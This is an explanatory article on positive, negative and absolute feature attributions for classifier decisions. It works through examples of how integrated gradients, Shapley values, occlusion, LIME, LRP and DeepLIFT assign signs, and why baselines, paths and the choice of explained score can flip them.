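# Positive, negative and absolute attributions in explanations of classifier decisions

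## What do positive, negative and absolute attributions say about a decision?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. A feature attribution explains one decision by giving each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its contribution to the result. People usually view these numbers as a heatmap over an image or as coloured shading behind words.

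An attribution is positive if a feature raises the classifier's score and negative if it lowers it. In a film review, for example, one word can raise the score for "favourable" while another lowers it. Anyone who draws a map of these values must choose whether and how to show their signs. A positive-only map keeps the positive values and sets the rest to zero, and a negative-only map keeps only the negative ones. An absolute map shows the size of each value without its sign, while a signed map shows both positive and negative values, usually in two colours. All four maps come from the same computation, but they can give a reader quite different ideas of why the classifier decided as it did.

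### From scores to attributions

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the simplest case, logistic regression with two classes. The classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight, then sums the products and a constant called the bias. The result is the logit, z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability p.

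The logit is also the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit of 0 means even odds, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. With three or more classes, each class has its own weights and logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities sum to one.

An attribution always concerns a single output, the explained score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define the task as choosing one target output and determining how much each input feature contributes to it. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or an empty text. In their survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature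 Attribution*, describe each attribution as a signed contribution, and give the property that most of the methods aim for:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the explained score, x the input, x′ the baseline and a_i the attribution of feature i. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, f(x) − f(x′), and some of them can be negative.

Suppose a small linear classifier receives a film review that contains the words "superb", "moving", "but" and "dull". The classifier outputs one logit, for the class "favourable". (The two classes are usually called "positive" and "negative", but those names could be confused with the signs of the attributions.) The classifier has no bias term, so the baseline, an empty review, has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The contributions are +2.0 for "superb", +1.0 for "moving", +0.3 for "but" and −2.5 for "dull". They add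 up to a logit of +0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.69, so the classifier labels the review favourable. "Superb" multiplies the odds of "favourable" by about 7.4, and "dull" divides them by about 12.

The example uses a linear model so that the four numbers don't depend on which of the five attribution methods compared by Ancona and colleagues is used. They proved that all five give the same answer on a linear model. On deep networks the methods can diverge, because one number per feature cannot capture how features interact.

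### Sensitivity and contribution

Two quantities are called attribution, and their signs mean different things. Sensitivity is the gradient, or how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Contribution is the feature's share of the difference between the score on the input and the score on the baseline. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, explains both for images. A positive gradient means that a higher colour value in a pixel would raise the prediction. Contributions divide the difference in score between the actual image and a reference image among the pixels.

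For a linear classifier, the sensitivity to a feature, meaning the gradient of the score with respect to it, is the feature's weight. The contribution, with a baseline of zero, is the weight times the feature's value. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) uses this case as the starting point for attribution methods in general. The weights describe the classifier, but only the products account for the score of a particular image. If "dull" appeared twice in the film review, its contribution would double to −5.0, while the sensitivity would stay at −2.5 per occurrence.

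Features can also rank differently by weight than by contribution. Jurafsky and Martin describe a film-review classifier that gives a weight of 2.0 to the presence of an exclamation mark and 0.7 to the logarithm of the review's length. Their sample review has no exclamation mark, so the feature with the larger weight contributes nothing, while the log length contributes 0.7 × 4.19, or about 2.9. Ancona and colleagues give an example in which capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

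The gap can be much wider in nonlinear models. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then flattens out. At x = 1 the gradient is only about 0.034, so a sensitivity map would show the feature as nearly irrelevant. Measured from a baseline of 0, however, the feature contributes about 0.993, which is the whole score.

The baseline matters even in the linear case. *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a tutorial for the SHAP software library, measures contributions from the average review instead of an empty one. A word's contribution is then its weight times the difference between its value in this review and its average value. Absent words can therefore contribute too, so a review without the word "bad" gets a positive contribution from its absence. The film-review numbers above are measured from an empty review, so words missing from the film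 review contribute zero.

### Four displays of the same numbers

Software offers the choice of display as a setting. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, has an option called "sign" with the values positive, negative, absolute value and all. Seldon's library Alibi Explain has the same four. In both, the default is the absolute value, so a user who never touches the setting gets a map without signs. Applied to the film review, the four options give these values:

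| Word | Signed | Positive-only | Negative-only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| moving | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| but | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| dull | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | +0.8 | +3.3 | −2.5 | 5.8 |

The positive-only map highlights three words, all in favour of the decision, and leaves "dull" blank, like a word the classifier ignores. A reader might wonder why the probability is only 0.69, since a logit of 3.3 would give 0.96.

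The negative-only map shows one piece of evidence against the favourable label and none of the evidence that outweighed it. A reader who had not been told the outcome could easily guess that the classifier had labelled the review unfavourable. The map works well for the narrow purpose of showing what held the score down.

The absolute map keeps all four words and ranks "dull" first, with 43% of the total. This ranking is correct by size, since no other single word moved the logit as far. But a reader who knows that the decision was "favourable" will probably take "dull" as the main reason for it, when it was the strongest evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues excluded saliency maps, which show the absolute value of the gradient, from their comparison because absolute values don't distinguish positive from negative evidence.

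Only the signed map shows the conflict between two words of praise and a "but" on one side and a single strong criticism on the other. Signed maps can also show conflicting evidence in images. Zintgraf and colleagues (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, coloured evidence for a class red and evidence against it blue. When they explained the class "tabby cat" in the image network GoogLeNet, the cat's ear was strongly red and large parts of its face were blue. They suggest that the network associated the face more with another kind of cat. In a picture of a penguin, the head was evidence for the class in one network, VGG, and against it in another, AlexNet. An absolute map would mark the head in both cases without showing this difference.

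However, a signed map can mislead if its signs are wrong. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods predicted the sign of attributions poorly on Inception V3, a large image network, which made the heatmaps noisy. The contributions in the film review are exact, so they don't have this problem.

### Net value, positive mass and negative mass

Positive mass, P, is the sum of the positive attributions, which is 3.3 in the table. Negative mass, N, is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, here 2.5. The net value is P − N, or 0.8, and the absolute total is P + N, or 5.8. The probability depends only on the net value and the baseline score (0 here), so it does not reflect how much evidence cancelled out.

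A second review contains only one word that the classifier recognises, which contributes +0.8. The logit is again +0.8 and the probability again 0.69, but P is now 0.8 and N is zero, so no evidence counts against the decision. The classifier's output is the same for both reviews. A positive-only map, if anything, makes the first look like the clearer case, because it shows 3.3 units of support for the first review and only 0.8 for the second.

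Removing "dull" from the first review raises the probability of "favourable" from 0.69 to 0.96. Removing "superb" lowers it to 0.23, and removing "moving" lowers it to 0.45, so removing either word reverses the decision. In the second review, removing the only recognised word only returns the probability to 0.5. Two decisions with the same confidence can therefore depend on their inputs in very different ways, and the masses partly indicate this.

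Heavy cancellation is easy to find in ordinary examples. In the sample review that Jurafsky and Martin use, words of praise contribute +7.5, pronouns +1.5 and the review's length about +2.9. Words of criticism contribute −10.0 and the word "no" −1.2. The positive mass is about 11.9 and the negative mass is 11.2. With a bias of 0.1, the logit is 0.83 and the probability is 0.70. That is almost the same as in the two reviews above, but the net value is only about 3% of the absolute total.

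### "Positive" means towards the explained class

A positive attribution means that a feature raises the explained score, which can be good or bad depending on what the score measures. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a cough that doubles the odds that a patient has the flu. The cough gets a positive value even though having the flu is bad for the patient.

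Even specialists can easily mistake which class a positive attribution supports. The SHAP tutorial on film reviews says that "higher SHAP values means the review is more likely to be negative". Its next sentence says that the red features, which have positive values, increase the chance of a positive review. Only the second statement can be right, given how the tutorial's code labels the reviews.

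Colours can also mislead readers, because red has opposite meanings in SHAP and Captum. In SHAP's text display, red marks words that raise the model's output and blue marks words that lower it. Captum's default signed map uses green for positive values and red for negative ones. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist in which authors state which output they explained and whether the displayed values are signed or absolute. This would prevent most of these misreadings.

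With two classes and a log-odds score, a contribution for one class is an equal contribution against the other. Because the sigmoid satisfies 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), the logit and every contribution to it change sign when the explained class changes from "favourable" to "unfavourable". In the film review, the contributions to "unfavourable" are +2.5 for "dull", −2.0 for "superb", −1.0 for "moving" and −0.3 for "but". The positive-only map for one class therefore contains the same words as the negative-only map for the other. The absolute map is identical for both classes, so readers cannot tell from it which class was explained.

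Weight of evidence helps to explain why this symmetry holds and where it stops. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines the weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h as the logarithm of P(e | h) / P(e | not h). A positive value raises the log-odds of h and a negative value lowers them. The contributions in a logistic regression add up on the same log-odds scale, but they need not equal these log ratios, because training fits all the weights together. Swapping the two hypotheses inverts the fraction, which reverses the sign of its logarithm. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) notes that h can be compared with any other hypothesis, not only with "not h". With two classes, there is only one alternative, because "not favourable" means "unfavourable".

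With three classes, a feature can be evidence for more than one class. Jurafsky and Martin give a classifier that sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral, where an exclamation mark has a weight of +3.5 for the positive class, +3.1 for the negative class and −5.3 for the neutral one. Explanations of the positive and negative classes will both show the exclamation mark as supporting evidence, because people use it in both enthusiastic and angry texts. A map for the neutral class will show it as strong opposing evidence, but not which of the other two classes it supports.

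## How are signed attributions calculated?

The film review example used a linear model, on which the main methods for measuring contributions agree. On a nonlinear model, they can disagree even about whether a feature supports or opposes the decision, because they compare the input with different things. For example, suppose the explained score is f(x) = 3x − x², with an input of x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The score rises from 0 at the baseline to a peak of 2.25 at x = 1.5, then falls to 2 at the input. The feature has raised the score by 2 overall, but increasing the feature further would lower the score.

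### The gradient and gradient times input

The raw gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the score at the input, so its sign shows only whether a small increase in feature i would raise or lower the score. In the example, the gradient is 3 − 2x = −1, even though the feature did not count against the decision.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, rewrite fourteen methods as ways of dividing up a Taylor expansion, which approximates the model by a polynomial. They show that gradient times input keeps only the first-order terms. In effect, it assumes that the slope at the input stays the same all the way to zero. On this assumption, a positive attribution means that setting the feature to zero would lower the score, and a negative one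 means that doing so would raise the score. In the example, gradient times input gives 2 × (−1) = −2, although the feature's actual contribution is +2. The sign also depends on the feature's own value, so a negative value with a negative gradient gets a positive attribution.

The size of an attribution can be as misleading as its sign. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. A ReLU is a common unit in deep networks that leaves positive values unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. When the input x is just above 10, this unit's output is barely more than zero, but gradient times input attributes about +10 to x. The bias contributes the offsetting −10, which a map of the input features cannot show.

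### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so all the features move together. A positive attribution means that feature i's movement along this line raises the score on balance, and a negative one means that it lowers it. In the example, the slope falls evenly from 3 to −1, so its average is 1. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of +2, which is the net of a rise of 2.25 and a fall of 0.25.

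Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, the property that contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). At each small step along the line from x′ to x, the change in the score is the sum, over features, of each feature's slope times the distance it moves. Adding all these terms gives the total change in the score, and adding only the terms for one feature gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change.

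*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that completeness also gives the signs a definite meaning. An attribution of +2 is two units of increase between baseline and input, and −2 is two units of decrease. The attributions cannot add up correctly without negative values. In the film review, the supporting words alone would add up to more than the logit, so "dull" must get a negative attribution. If an input scores below its baseline, the attributions must have a negative total, which methods that drop negative values cannot produce.

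Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose a condition they call non-decreasing positivity: if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the score, whatever the order, then no attribution should be negative, because no feature contributed to a decrease. Even when the score does fall along some routes from baseline to input, it is possible that no feature receives a negative attribution.

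Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Sarpong and Commey show in their 2026 taxonomy that integrating the gradient along any smooth path from baseline to input, not just a straight line, gives the same total, but the path determines how much of it each feature gets.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to define SHAP values, with features as the players. Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S are known, and let d be the number of features. The attribution of feature i is

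φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. A plus therefore means that revealing the feature raises the expected score on average over all orders, and a minus means that it lowers it. A feature with a plus can still lower the score in many of the orders.

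The base value, φ₀, is the expected score when no features are known. SHAP values add up to the score minus φ₀, so they satisfy completeness with an average prediction as the reference. Calculating them exactly requires v for all 2ᵈ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually approximates the values or uses the structure of particular models.

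### Occlusion and local linear models

Occlusion removes one feature and records the difference:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

"Without" usually means that a baseline value, such as zero or a grey patch, replaces the feature. A positive attribution means that the score falls when the feature is removed and the others stay the same, and a negative attribution means that it rises. This method's attributions are the easiest to interpret of all those covered here. In Shapley terms, the method measures only the case in which feature i is added last, after all the others.

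Shapley values and occlusion can give the same word opposite signs. Suppose that each of two words raises a review's score by 1 on its own, but the pair raises it by only 0.5, perhaps because the classifier has learned that people use them together sarcastically. Each word's Shapley value is the average of +1 (when it comes first) and −0.5 (when it comes second), which is +0.25. Occlusion gives each word −0.5, since deleting either one raises the score from 0.5 to 1. Both results are correct, because each word raises the score on average over the two orders but lowers it when the other word is already present.

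Occlusion also does not satisfy completeness. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get an attribution of zero even though together they produce the whole output.

LIME, another widely used method, removes many combinations of features and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Each combination is a list z of ones (feature present) and zeros (feature absent). LIME chooses the coefficients φ that minimise

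Σ π(z) × [f(z) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ]² + Ω

where f(z) is the classifier's score on the altered input, π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The attribution of feature i is its coefficient φᵢ. A plus means that, in the fitted model, altered inputs that contain the feature score higher than otherwise identical ones that lack it. A minus means that they score lower.

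The coefficients need not add up to the difference between the scores of the original input and the empty one, because the fitted line need not pass through either score. Lundberg and Lee trace this to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. They derived different weights, with which the same regression returns Shapley values. These weights are infinite for the original input and the empty one, which forces the fit through both points and so restores completeness.

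### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the explained score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. Under the epsilon rule, as Ancona and colleagues write it, input i receives the following from neuron j:

Rᵢ = zᵢ / (z + ε × sign(z)) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the input's activation times its weight, z is the sum of all such terms plus the neuron's bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by a value near zero. If z and Rⱼ are both positive, a positive attribution means the input raised the neuron's total, and a negative one means it lowered it. If the neuron counts against the class, Rⱼ is negative and the signs reverse.

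The film-review classifier works like a single neuron with z = 0.8. With ε = 0, "superb" gets 2.0 / 0.8, or 250% of the relevance, and "dull" gets about −313%. Multiplying these shares by the score of 0.8 recovers the contributions of +2.0 and −2.5. Such large percentages are normal when opposing inputs nearly cancel, and ε is added to the denominator to limit them. But ε also absorbs some relevance, so with ε = 0.1 the attributions add up to 0.71 instead of 0.8. Biases in deeper networks absorb relevance too, so completeness holds only approximately.

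Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, so the signs have the same meaning. The equivalence fails for other units because the epsilon rule uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input instead of the unit's slope. For example, a sigmoid unit with an input of −0.1 outputs about 0.475, so the ratio is about −4.75, although the slope is about +0.25. They found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid units, and suspect that extreme ratios are the cause.

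### When opposing effects cancel

The function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)² measures how far apart two features are. At the input (1, 1) the features match and the score is 0, the same as at the baseline (0, 0). Yet both features clearly matter, since changing either one alone raises the score to 1. The methods give these values:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
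| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change x₁ first, then x₂ | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change x₂ first, then x₁ | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Local linear model | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

(The Shapley values use the baseline for missing features. The local linear model has no complexity penalty and gives a weight of 1 to the full input, 0.5 to each input with one feature missing and 0.25 to the empty one.)

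Changing x₁ first raises the score from 0 to 1, so x₁ gets +1. Changing x₂ then returns it to 0, so x₂ gets −1. Reversing the order swaps the signs, so each feature's Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is zero. Integrated gradients also give both features zero, because the features are equal all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the slope is zero wherever they are equal.

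The framework of Deng and colleagues shows how the attributions cancel. The function expands to x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. Each feature gets +1 from its own square. The last term equals −2 and is shared by both features. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both split it evenly, so each feature also gets −1. The two methods can split other shared terms differently. For x₁²x₂, integrated gradients give two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂, in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values give each feature half.

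A better path would not solve the problem. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the function unchanged, and here both features have the same value and baseline. A method that treats interchangeable features alike must therefore give them equal attributions. If it also satisfies completeness, they must sum to zero, so both are zero. The results of +1 and −1 are nonzero only because they come from choosing one order over the other.

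Taking absolute values after averaging does not recover the lost information, because the absolute value of zero is zero. A classifier that ignored both features would produce the same map. To preserve the information, a method would have to take absolute values before averaging. For Shapley values, that would give each feature 1, but the attributions would then add up to 2 even though the score has not changed. A similar loss can occur later, when software adds up a pixel's colour channels for display.

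Occlusion and the local linear model avoid the cancellation because their attributions don't have to add up to the score difference. They correctly give both features negative attributions, since each feature lowers the score when the other is present. Sarpong and Commey attribute such disagreements to five choices built into the methods: how to define the score when features are missing, which baseline to use, which path to follow, which altered inputs to test, and which quantity to pass back through the network. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the classifier only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

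### Separating positive and negative parts inside the network

Cancellation can also happen inside a single neuron, where a method can address it. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back through the network. Its simpler version, the Rescale rule, uses only a neuron's net change, while the RevealCancel rule separates the inputs that raise the neuron's activation from those that lower it.

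Let Δx⁺ be the total upward push, Δx⁻ the total downward push, x⁰ the neuron's total input on the baseline, and f the neuron's nonlinear function. RevealCancel sets the positive part of the neuron's change to

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁺ is the average of the upward push's effect when applied before the downward push and its effect when applied after. Swapping the plus and minus signs gives the formula for Δy⁻. The two parts are Shapley values for a game whose two players are the upward and downward pushes.

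Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the RevealCancel rule with a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, computed as x₁ − h, where h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. The hidden unit h receives +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂, and stays at zero. Because h hasn't changed, the Rescale rule passes nothing back through it, so x₁ gets the full +1 and x₂ gets zero. RevealCancel instead averages the effect of each contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. The +1 raises h by 1 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, which averages to +0.5. The −3 has no effect if it comes first but lowers h by 1 if it comes second, which averages to −0.5. The network subtracts h, so these signs flip. x₁ gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and x₂ gets +0.5 because it keeps h from rising.

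Integrated gradients match the Rescale rule here, and Shapley values match RevealCancel. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. But a zero for x₂ is misleading to anyone who wants to know which inputs the output depends on, because the output would have been 0 if x₂ had stayed at 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on simulated DNA sequences. They trained a network whose tasks included detecting whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, so each pattern should count as supporting evidence. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total attribution of zero or less. RevealCancel corrected this but amplified noise, because it can credit inputs for effects that never activated a neuron. The cleanest results came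 from using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the earlier ones.

Deng and colleagues describe RevealCancel and two variants of LRP with one pair of formulas. If a neuron has relevance R and a net change of Δy, then an input that pushes it up gets

aᵢ = (input i's push / total upward push) × (Δy⁺ / Δy) × R

An input that pushes y down gets the same expression, but with the total downward push and Δy⁻. The methods differ only in how they choose Δy⁺ and Δy⁻. The alpha-beta rule of LRP sets them to αΔy and −βΔy, with α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, a net change of 1 becomes +2 and −1, whatever the actual pushes were. Deep Taylor decomposition assigns the whole change to the upward side, so no attributions are negative. RevealCancel takes each Taylor expansion term that combines upward and downward inputs and splits it equally between the two sides. Deng and colleagues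 consider this assignment correct, but reject the other two rules for assigning effects of one group of inputs to the other.

RevealCancel still misses some cancellations. If a ReLU receives +1 and −1 from a baseline of zero, the net change is zero and the rule recovers +0.5 and −0.5. If the unit squares its input instead, as in (x₁ − x₂)², the +1 contribution raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second, so its average effect is zero. The same is true of the −1 contribution. Separating the inputs by sign helps only if each group's effect on the output doesn't reverse with the order in which the groups are added.

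### Exact calculation

Software usually approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a finite number of steps, and too few steps can produce the wrong sign. For f(x) = 3x − x² at x = 2, a single step that uses the gradient at the input gives −2, the same as gradient times input. Two equal steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give 0, and 20 steps give +1.8. The exact value is +2. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the score difference reveals such errors. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the method usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

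*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the approximation by changing the classifier. Its method, APEX, is for graph neural networks, which process data made of linked nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule. APEX replaces the usual nonlinear units with polynomials of the form z + θz², where θ is a learned parameter. With L blocks of these units, the logit is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ in the input features. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard integration technique, then gives the exact integral from the gradients at 2ᴸ⁻¹ points, so three blocks need four gradient calculations. The one-feature example needs a single point, halfway along the line, where the slope is 1, which gives an attribution of exactly +2.

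In tests on five sets of graphs, Feng and colleagues report competitive accuracy and attributions that matched the model's behaviour more closely than those of the other methods they tested. The guarantee applies only to networks built in this way, and only to their logits, because softmax is not a polynomial. APEX adds up the signed attributions of each node's features, which preserves completeness but lets opposing values within a node cancel. Exact integration does not prevent cancellation between features either. For example, the function (x₁ − x₂)² is a polynomial, but its exact integrated gradients at (1, 1) are both zero.

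## What can turn a positive attribution into a negative one?

An attribution can change sign even when it is calculated exactly and the classifier and input stay the same. This can happen if the attribution is for a different output, uses a different baseline or follows a different path from baseline to input.

### A different explained score

Suppose an image classifier with three classes (cat, lynx and car) is given a photograph of an animal with pointed ears. With the ears covered, the logits are 1 for cat, 1 for lynx and 0 for car. The ears add 1 to the cat logit, 2 to the lynx logit and nothing to the car logit, so the full photograph has logits of 2, 3 and 0.

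The ears' attribution to the cat logit is +1. But the softmax function gives a cat probability of 0.42 without the ears and 0.26 with them, so their attribution to the cat probability is −0.16. Both attributions are correct because the ears raise the cat logit but raise the lynx logit more, which increases the lynx probability from 0.42 to 0.71 and lowers the probabilities of the other two classes.

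Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If ξ_y is the feature's contribution to the logit of class y, and k stands for any other class, the condition is

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_k)]

The first inequality means that the feature raises the logit of y. The second means that this increase is smaller, on an exponential scale, than the average change in the other classes' logits. The average weights each of these classes by its probability when the feature is absent, rescaled so the weights sum to one. The theorem of Cai and colleagues states that a weak positive contributor always has a negative attribution to the probability of y.

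The ears meet the condition. Their contribution of 1 to the cat logit gives e¹, or about 2.72. Without the ears, lynx has a weight of 0.731 and car a weight of 0.269, so the weighted average for these two classes is 0.731 × e² + 0.269 × e⁰, or about 5.67. In the softmax function, the ears multiply the cat's term by 2.72 but the sum of all the terms by 4.42, so the cat probability falls.

The weights also make the sign depend on what else is in the picture. If the photograph also showed a car, and the car logit were 3 instead of 0, the average would drop to 1.76. The same ears, with the same contributions to every logit, would then raise the cat probability from 0.11 to 0.16.

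The theorem assumes that one can remove a feature cleanly, but gradients follow a similar rule. The gradient of the cat probability is that probability times the difference between the gradient of the cat logit and the probability-weighted average gradient of all the logits. A small change that raises the cat logit by less than the weighted average increase across all the logits therefore lowers the cat probability.

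Features that several classes share are likely to get negative attributions even when they are part of the object. Cai and colleagues show a handwritten 7 in which the negative pixels form a 1, and a 9 in which they form a 4. They use this effect to explain why tests that retrain a classifier can underrate good explanation methods.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the effect of other classes, but a classifier's predictions do not determine its individual logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add the same arbitrary function of the input, g(x), to all the logits. This multiplies every exponentiated logit by exp(g(x)), which softmax cancels. The probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input, but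 the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

For example, suppose someone alters the cat and lynx classifier so that it subtracts 2 from all three logits whenever the ears are visible. The full photograph now has logits of 0, 1 and −2 instead of 2, 3 and 0. All the probabilities are the same as before, but the ears' attribution to the cat logit has changed from +1 to −1. The table compares the ears' attributions to several scores before and after the change:

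| Explained score | Original classifier | Altered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | +1 | −1 |
| Cat logit minus lynx logit | −1 | −1 |
| Cat logit minus car logit | +1 | +1 |
| Log-odds of cat against all other classes | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Cat probability | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Only the first row changes. Subtracting one logit from another avoids the problem because both contain the same g(x), which cancels. The difference between the cat and lynx logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so classifiers that assign the same probabilities have the same difference.

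However, someone must choose the class to compare with, and this choice can change the sign of an attribution. The ears are evidence against "cat" if the alternative is "lynx" but evidence for it if the alternative is "car". The log-odds of "cat" against everything else combine the alternatives into one score. The ears contribute ξ_y − ln E[exp(ξ_k)], or 1 − ln 5.67, to this score. Their contribution is negative exactly when the second inequality of Cai and colleagues holds. The film-review classifier does not require this choice because its only logit is already the log-odds of its two classes.

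*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on VGG19, a large image network. A change that left the network's probabilities intact strongly distorted the heatmaps explaining its logits but did not alter those explaining its probabilities.

This was a deliberate alteration, and the logit gradients of ordinary networks usually look sensible even though the training loss doesn't rule out an arbitrary g. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logit for a class can also measure how typical an image is of that class, and ordinary training may make this measure roughly match real images. When they trained networks to improve this match, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and worsening the match had the opposite effect. On this view, a positive attribution to the cat logit means that a feature makes the image more typical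 of cats, but the same feature could make it even more typical of lynxes.

### A different baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse an attribution's sign even in a linear model. Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the model gives the pixel a weight of 1. If the pixel's value is 0.2, it contributes 1 × (0.2 − 0) = +0.2 against a black baseline, 1 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.8 against a white baseline, and 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3 against a mid-grey baseline. All three attributions satisfy completeness. The attribution is negative whenever the baseline is brighter than the pixel, because the pixel then lowers the score relative to the baseline.

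Users can change the baseline without noticing, because software often sets it to zero and the meaning of zero depends on how the data encode brightness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for recognising handwritten digits. They have the same weights and give the same output for every image, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Zero therefore means black for the first network and white for the second.

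In the second encoding, the pixel above has a value of −0.8, so gradient times input gives −0.8 instead of +0.2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also differed between the two networks. They agreed when the baseline was a black image, because it was then the same image for both networks. Raw gradients agreed too, since they do not use a baseline.

### A different path

The sign of an attribution can also depend on the method, even when the explained score and baseline are the same, because methods can move from the baseline to the input in different ways. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ − 0.4x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 0.6 at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients give x₂ one third of the first term, so its attribution is 0.33 − 0.4, or about −0.07. Shapley values give it half of that term, so its attribution is +0.1.

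Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that, in their version of integrated gradients, the sign of the average gradient depends on how much of the line from the input towards the baseline the average covers. A perturbation level, σ, sets this portion, and σ = 1 covers the whole line.

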